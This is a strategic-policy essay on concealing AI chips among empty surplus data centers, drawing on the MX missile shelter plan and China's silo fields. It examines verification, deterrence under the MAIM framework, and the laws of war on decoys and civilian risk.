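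In the 1970s the Soviet Union built submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home, where the US Navy's undersea microphones worked badly. The Navy responded by following submarines from the moment they left port, towing sensitive sonar behind ships, and reportedly tapping Soviet undersea cables. David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that he could identify individual Soviet submarines and know exactly where they were.

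The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. In 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent program to target them. According to an official history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. Long and Green think that intercepted radio messages helped, because a missile launcher traveled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and they had to talk to one another. But the government has blacked out two pages about this effort in the official history, and much of Long and Green's case rests on hints. They also don't say whether an American first strike would have succeeded.

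Scholars who think mobile missiles remain hard to find cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green reply that this was a poor test because the coalition had not mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places before the war, Iraqi crews avoided radio, and pilots took few risks against missiles that carried only conventional explosives. They may be right about nuclear missiles, which an attacker would study for years. But the Scud hunt is a documented combat failure, and most of the successes they infer against mobile missiles are still secret.

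Neither side's evidence is very relevant to dummies, because the Soviet submarines and the Scuds mainly hid by moving. It is more relevant to what patient surveillance can achieve. Hobson, who compared ways of basing missiles, concluded that mobile missiles are secure if they spread out at random over large areas, but not if they bunch at known garrisons. Data centers are more like the garrisons, because a rival can map every site in peacetime and photograph it for years, and chips that take four to eight weeks to move cannot be moved out in time after a warning.

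## What hidden capacity does to deterrence and verification

The Air Force wanted to stop the Soviet Union from finding any particular MX missile, but it also needed the Soviets to be able to confirm by satellite that there were only 200 of them. A state that hid AI chips among surplus sites would face the same problem if it signed an agreement limiting its computing capacity. Without an agreement, its rivals would act on their guesses about how much capacity it had.

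### Counting missiles without finding them

SALT II required each side to deploy its missiles in a way that the other could verify with its own satellites. According to GAO, the Air Force planned to let the Soviets count the missiles before it hid them. Workers would assemble every missile and launcher in a separate area that satellites could easily photograph. The special vehicles that then carried the missiles to the clusters would be too large and heavy to travel on anything but strengthened roads. A barrier would block the road into each cluster, and removing it to deliver a missile would leave a visible trace. Soviet analysts could therefore count the missiles entering each cluster, and check that no more followed, without learning which of the 23 shelters held one.

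Each shelter would also have two view ports in its roof. At least once a year, crews would dig away five feet of earth and open the ports so that satellites could see inside. This would nearly defeat the purpose of the shelters, because a view clear enough to tell a missile from a simulator would also reveal which shelter held the missile. The Air Force would then have to move it.

The barriers, view ports and other extra features would cost about $1 billion, or roughly 3 percent of the system's total cost. GAO concluded in 1981 that the controlled assembly and delivery of missiles should be enough to prevent secret additions. It thought some of the extra features, especially the view ports, were unnecessary and recommended that the Secretary of Defense reconsider them. The Department of Defense planned to do more than the treaty required in order to set a precedent, hoping that the Soviet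 Union would make any mobile missiles of its own equally easy to count.

The Office of Technology Assessment worried more about the empty shelters. The arms control chapter of its 1981 report, *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, points out that a shelter system has roads, crews and hiding places for many more missiles than its owner declares. If the Soviet Union built such a system, it could stockpile missiles and quickly move them into empty shelters, openly or in secret. New silos, by contrast, take a long time to build, and satellites would probably see the work.

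The two governments also disagreed about whether an empty shelter was a missile launcher. The Soviet Union considered each one a fixed launcher, and SALT II would have banned new fixed launchers. The United States replied that a shelter could not launch a missile without the separate launcher that carried the power supply and communications.

### A declared total for chips

A powered shell could cause the same disagreement. Suppose a state has five sites filled with chips and 15 empty ones, each with a capacity of 100 megawatts, and signs a treaty limiting it to 500 megawatts of AI computing. Its rival could object that the state's buildings can support two gigawatts. If the state also had chips in storage, it might fill the empty sites within weeks. The treaty would have to limit stored chips as well as installed ones.

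The chip factory is the equivalent of the missile assembly area. Inspectors at TSMC, the main producer of advanced chips, could count most of them before the owner hid them. They could then compare the count with the state's declared total without learning where the chips went. This would work less well for chips that TSMC had already sold, or that smugglers or an undeclared factory had supplied.

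Inspectors could also send electronic challenges to the chips, and each chip would use a secret key to answer. If the owner relayed all the answers through one office, their timing would not reveal the chips' locations. But this would only confirm that the declared chips existed, and the owner could still have others.

Inspectors would probably want to look inside the buildings at some point. The owner could give them an encrypted list of which sites were filled. The inspectors would then choose a few sites at random, and the owner would decrypt those entries and let them into those buildings. If the owner listed five of 20 sites as filled but had secretly filled another five, four inspections would have a 72 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

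These visits would also help an attacker. If the owner was honest, four inspections would reveal one filled site and three empty ones on average. A rival that saw the results and destroyed ten sites would leave about 1.7 filled sites, compared with 2.5 if it had chosen at random. The Air Force could have moved its missiles to new shelters within hours of closing the view ports, but a data center owner would need weeks to move the chips out of an exposed site. A neutral agency could limit the damage by reporting only whether the entries were true, as long as none of its staff leaked what they saw.

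### Why hiding might calm a crisis

The Office of Technology Assessment saw a clear benefit in missiles that could survive an attack. An American president could wait out a crisis without worrying that the missiles would be destroyed before he could use them. Soviet leaders would gain little by striking first and would have less reason to fear an imminent American first strike.

The same argument for data centers assumes that a rival will attack only if it expects to do enough damage to justify the consequences, that surplus sites make that much damage unlikely, and that an owner feels less pressure to attack first or to rush if it expects its project to survive.

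A simple formula shows when the argument works. Let p be the chance that an attack stops the project, L the rival's loss if the project succeeds, and C the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. An attack is worthwhile for the rival if:

p × L > C

If a rival knows where both filled sites are and has reliable weapons, p is close to 1, so it attacks whenever L is greater than C. If the owner hides those two sites among 20 and the rival can destroy only ten, p falls to about one in four. The rival then attacks only if L is more than four times C. Hiding could therefore deter a rival that is moderately worried about the project and short of weapons.

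Hidden capacity would do much less to deter a desperate rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, compares a nuclear standoff with a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the standoff, each side can survive by waiting, because an attack would bring retaliation. In the paper's model of the race, whoever succeeds first will dominate everyone else, so waiting is not safe. If a rival believes this, L is so large that even a one-in-four chance may seem worth taking. The rival could also acquire ten more weapons and hit all 20 sites.

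A missile that survives an attack can retaliate, which raises C. A surviving data center continues the work that frightened the rival but cannot retaliate in this way, so surplus sites would need a separate threat of retaliation to deter an attack as the MX was meant to.

The other way to prevent an attack is to reduce L. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might persuade other countries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI against them. According to the paper, even a modest increase in their confidence might prevent a war. Hiding capacity makes this reassurance harder, because a state with 15 closed buildings would struggle to convince a nervous rival that they were all empty.

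### The dispute over visibility

Under MAIM, states are supposed to sabotage only the AI projects that threaten them, so they need to know what their rivals are doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that they often wouldn't know. He warns that a state might miss a breakthrough and be dominated, or mistake ordinary activity for a threat and attack without cause. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when China was preparing a national cloud service.

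Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors.
- A breakthrough might happen faster than spies could report it.
- Developers are spread across many companies and sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories working on leading models in the United States alone.
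- Spying can itself cause a crisis, partly because an agent who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

Surplus sites would make false alarms more likely, since a rival that saw 20 large data centers might reasonably assume that most were working. But if, as Arnold argues, counting data centers reveals little about how close a state is to superintelligence, then hiding what is in them conceals less than it seems to, which also weakens the case against hiding.

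In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would work even if states could see more. They compare it with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is a clear red line that the other side can see. AI improves gradually, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. A state might also build data centers underground or train models at scattered sites. If an attack succeeded, the victim could rebuild or continue elsewhere, and it might retaliate. They therefore think the threat of sabotage may not be believable.

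They also describe an alternative for the United States that resembles the idea behind surplus sites, though they do not mention empty buildings. The country could protect its AI projects, promise massive retaliation, and deliberately make it hard for an enemy to "judge where and how to strike". They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules. One of their objections was that governments considered missile attacks on data centers unacceptable. That objection is weaker now, because Iran, Ukraine and Russia have since attacked data centers with drones or missiles.

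In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that poor visibility could lead states to escalate early or by mistake, but they say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Their remedies include inspections, regular talks, and agreed steps of escalation. They also reject the demand for precise red lines, pointing out that no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response.

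Hendrycks and Khoja expect that AI systems doing research without human help would take months or years to reach superintelligence. That would give rivals time to notice and intervene. If it took only days, as Arnold fears it might, inspections would probably be too slow.

MAIM's defenders are only partly convincing on visibility. They are right that states would spy on one another and misjudge what they saw even if no one had proposed MAIM. But MAIM depends on states seeing enough to choose the right target, and it gives a government that expects its rivals to attack its data centers a reason to hide which ones matter.

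Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state took such measures and refused to negotiate, they think its rivals would have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. A large program of surplus sites might look like such an escalation, although a rival could not easily tell it from a company building ahead of demand.

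Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to be visible and vulnerable, and declaring a total number of chips would meet part of their concern. If a state disclosed how many chips it had and how it used them, but not where they were, its rivals could judge the threat but would still be less able to destroy the project. The remaining disagreement is about whether a state should accept that vulnerability, and few governments with something valuable to protect would do so willingly.

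### How a rival might respond

A rival that could not tell which sites were filled might attack earlier. The MX shelters would have protected very few missiles until the last shelters were finished, and surplus sites would have the same weakness. A rival that saw 15 powered shells under construction would know that its best chance to destroy the project was before the owner finished them.

The attack might also be wider, because the rival would have to hit empty sites as well as filled ones, or hit a power station that served several of them. It might also go beyond data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

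In a less violent outcome, the rival would turn to hacking and bribery, which empty buildings do not hinder. If these methods are enough, as Hendrycks and colleagues expected, surplus sites would change MAIM little and might make missile strikes less attractive than sabotage.

Uncertainty would be dangerous even if nobody intended to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two states may therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both may go to war expecting to win. The paper adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis. Surplus sites would make AI harder still to count, because buildings are one of the few parts of an AI program that outsiders can see.

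### China's missile silos

The closest case since the MX is a group of three fields of new missile silos in the deserts of northern China. Researchers at several private organizations, including the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), found them in commercial satellite images in 2021. The fields had room for up to 320 missiles. Some analysts suggested at the time that China might be copying the MX plan and leave many of the silos empty.

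In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, Congress required the Department of Defense to tell lawmakers if China had more land-based intercontinental missiles, more warheads on them, or more launchers, including silos, than the United States. In January 2023 the head of US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, reported that China had more launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Now Has More ICBM Launchers than the US* said it was unclear whether any of the new silos held missiles.

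Strategic Command's count of Chinese ICBM launchers almost certainly included empty silos, according to the figures in FAS's *STRATCOM Says China Has More ICBM Launchers Than The United States*. The United States had 450 silos, including 50 empty ones. FAS estimated that China had about 140 launchers with missiles outside its three new silo fields. To get a Chinese total above 450, Strategic Command had to include nearly all 320 new silos. FAS had not seen missiles loaded into any of them, and it thought that one of the fields had no finished silos yet.

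Strategic Command did not claim that the silos were full, and it told Congress that China had fewer missiles, and fewer warheads on them, than the United States. But four Republican lawmakers used the report to argue that deterring Russia and China would require "higher numbers and new capabilities" in the American arsenal. Federal Times' *China surpasses US in number of ICBM launchers* (2023) quotes a more cautious response from Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, who said launchers were only one measure and that Congress needed to understand the details first.

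The Pentagon continued to count empty silos. Its 2024 report on China's military gave a total of 550 launchers, and FAS's *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* could reach that total only by including all 320 silos. The Pentagon seemed to count a silo once China had finished building it, whether or not it held a missile.

In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, or about a third. Korda writes in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026) that FAS regularly checks the fields in commercial images and has not found enough evidence to confirm the estimate. He adds that the Pentagon may have information from spies or intercepted communications. More than four years after the discovery, outsiders knew where every silo was but could not say with confidence which ones were full.

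This is fairly good evidence that uncertainty about location can last, at least against people who rely on commercial images. That uncertainty may also be useful to China. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the expansion is mainly meant to ensure that some missiles survive an American attack. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos, it would need 640, slightly more than China's entire estimated arsenal of 620. China may also be adding targets outside the silos. A Reuters investigation by Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, used satellite images to identify a large network of new military sites nearby.

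A drawback for China is that uncertainty about which silos hold missiles may make it look stronger than it is. The official American count of launchers included every silo, loaded or empty, though the public record does not show how American war planners treat the silos in secret. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warned in 2023 that if the United States responded with more weapons, China and Russia might do the same.

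### Counting every shell as full

A rival could make the same assumption about data centers. A state with five filled sites and 15 surplus ones might appear to have four times as much computing as it does. Matching the extra 1.5 gigawatts with working data centers would cost the rival $57 billion at Epoch AI's prices, compared with $18 billion for the 15 powered shells. The first state might welcome the rival's spending, but the rival would gain 1.5 gigawatts of real computing while the surplus sites remained empty.

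The Office of Technology Assessment predicted a similar race over the MX. The United States could not stop building shelters until it had more of them than the Soviet Union had warheads to use against them. Soviet leaders would find it hard to stop adding warheads without clear evidence that the Americans had stopped building. Soviet negotiators could also have demanded large concessions in return for limiting their warheads, because the Americans needed the limit so badly. A state that relied on surplus data centers would be in the same weak position in any talks about drones or missiles.

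The rival might instead put every site on a target list. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) says military planners may come to target groups of data centers that train or run military AI, and cites the lists of airfields and missile silos that governments kept during the Cold War. A planner takes less risk by leaving an empty building on such a list than by mistakenly removing one that holds chips. The owner wants the rival to aim at empty sites because that leaves fewer weapons to aim at its chips, but people who live near those sites may object.

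### The law of war and the neighbors

The law of war allows decoys. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists them as lawful ruses, along with camouflage and misinformation, and a dummy building that looks like a military data center is an ordinary ruse of this kind. It does prohibit perfidy, such as pretending to be a civilian in order to kill an enemy.

An attacker may lawfully strike only military objectives, which are objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to data centers and explains that planned use counts as well as current use. An army's empty surplus site could therefore be a lawful target if the army planned to use it, but a cloud company's empty building would normally be a civilian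 object.

If there is doubt, the attacker must presume that a building is civilian. Iranian state television said that Iran had struck the Amazon sites to find out how they supported enemy forces, but according to Just Security, an attacker has to settle that question before striking. If a rival knows only that five of 20 commercial data centers do military work, each of the 20 has a one-in-four chance of being a lawful target, and attacking any of them would be hard to reconcile with the presumption. In practice the law might restrain the rival less, because the certainty it requires depends partly on how much the attacker stands to gain, and a government that feared for its survival would say the gain was large.

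Even when a data center is a lawful target, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Destroying one site brings less advantage if the owner can continue the same work elsewhere, and a low chance that the site is in use should also reduce the advantage. Uncertainty about which sites are in use could give civilians some legal protection if the attacker obeyed the law.

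Every party to a war, including the defender, must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Article 58 of the same treaty tells states to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, as far as they can. It does not mention decoys, but a state that puts one beside a town risks drawing an attack there, which is the danger the rule is meant to prevent. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but customary law still binds them to a general duty to take precautions.

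Just Security suggests that armed forces protect civilians by keeping military computing in separate data centers, as South Korea has done. This would make hiding military chips more expensive, because a state could no longer use its many commercial data centers as decoys and would have to build surplus sites, preferably in remote places. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend remote sites, so that rivals could attack AI projects without killing civilians.

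Empty sites increase the number of places an attack would hit. If a rival with ten weapons knows where five filled data centers are, it needs to strike only those five. If they are hidden among 15 empty ones and it strikes ten sites at random, on average 7.5 of them will be empty. Each empty site has an even chance of being hit, which puts its neighbors at risk. The drone attack on Amazon's data centers in the UAE, for example, caused serious fires. The neighbors could not properly weigh this risk, because the owner could not tell them the building was empty without the rival finding out.
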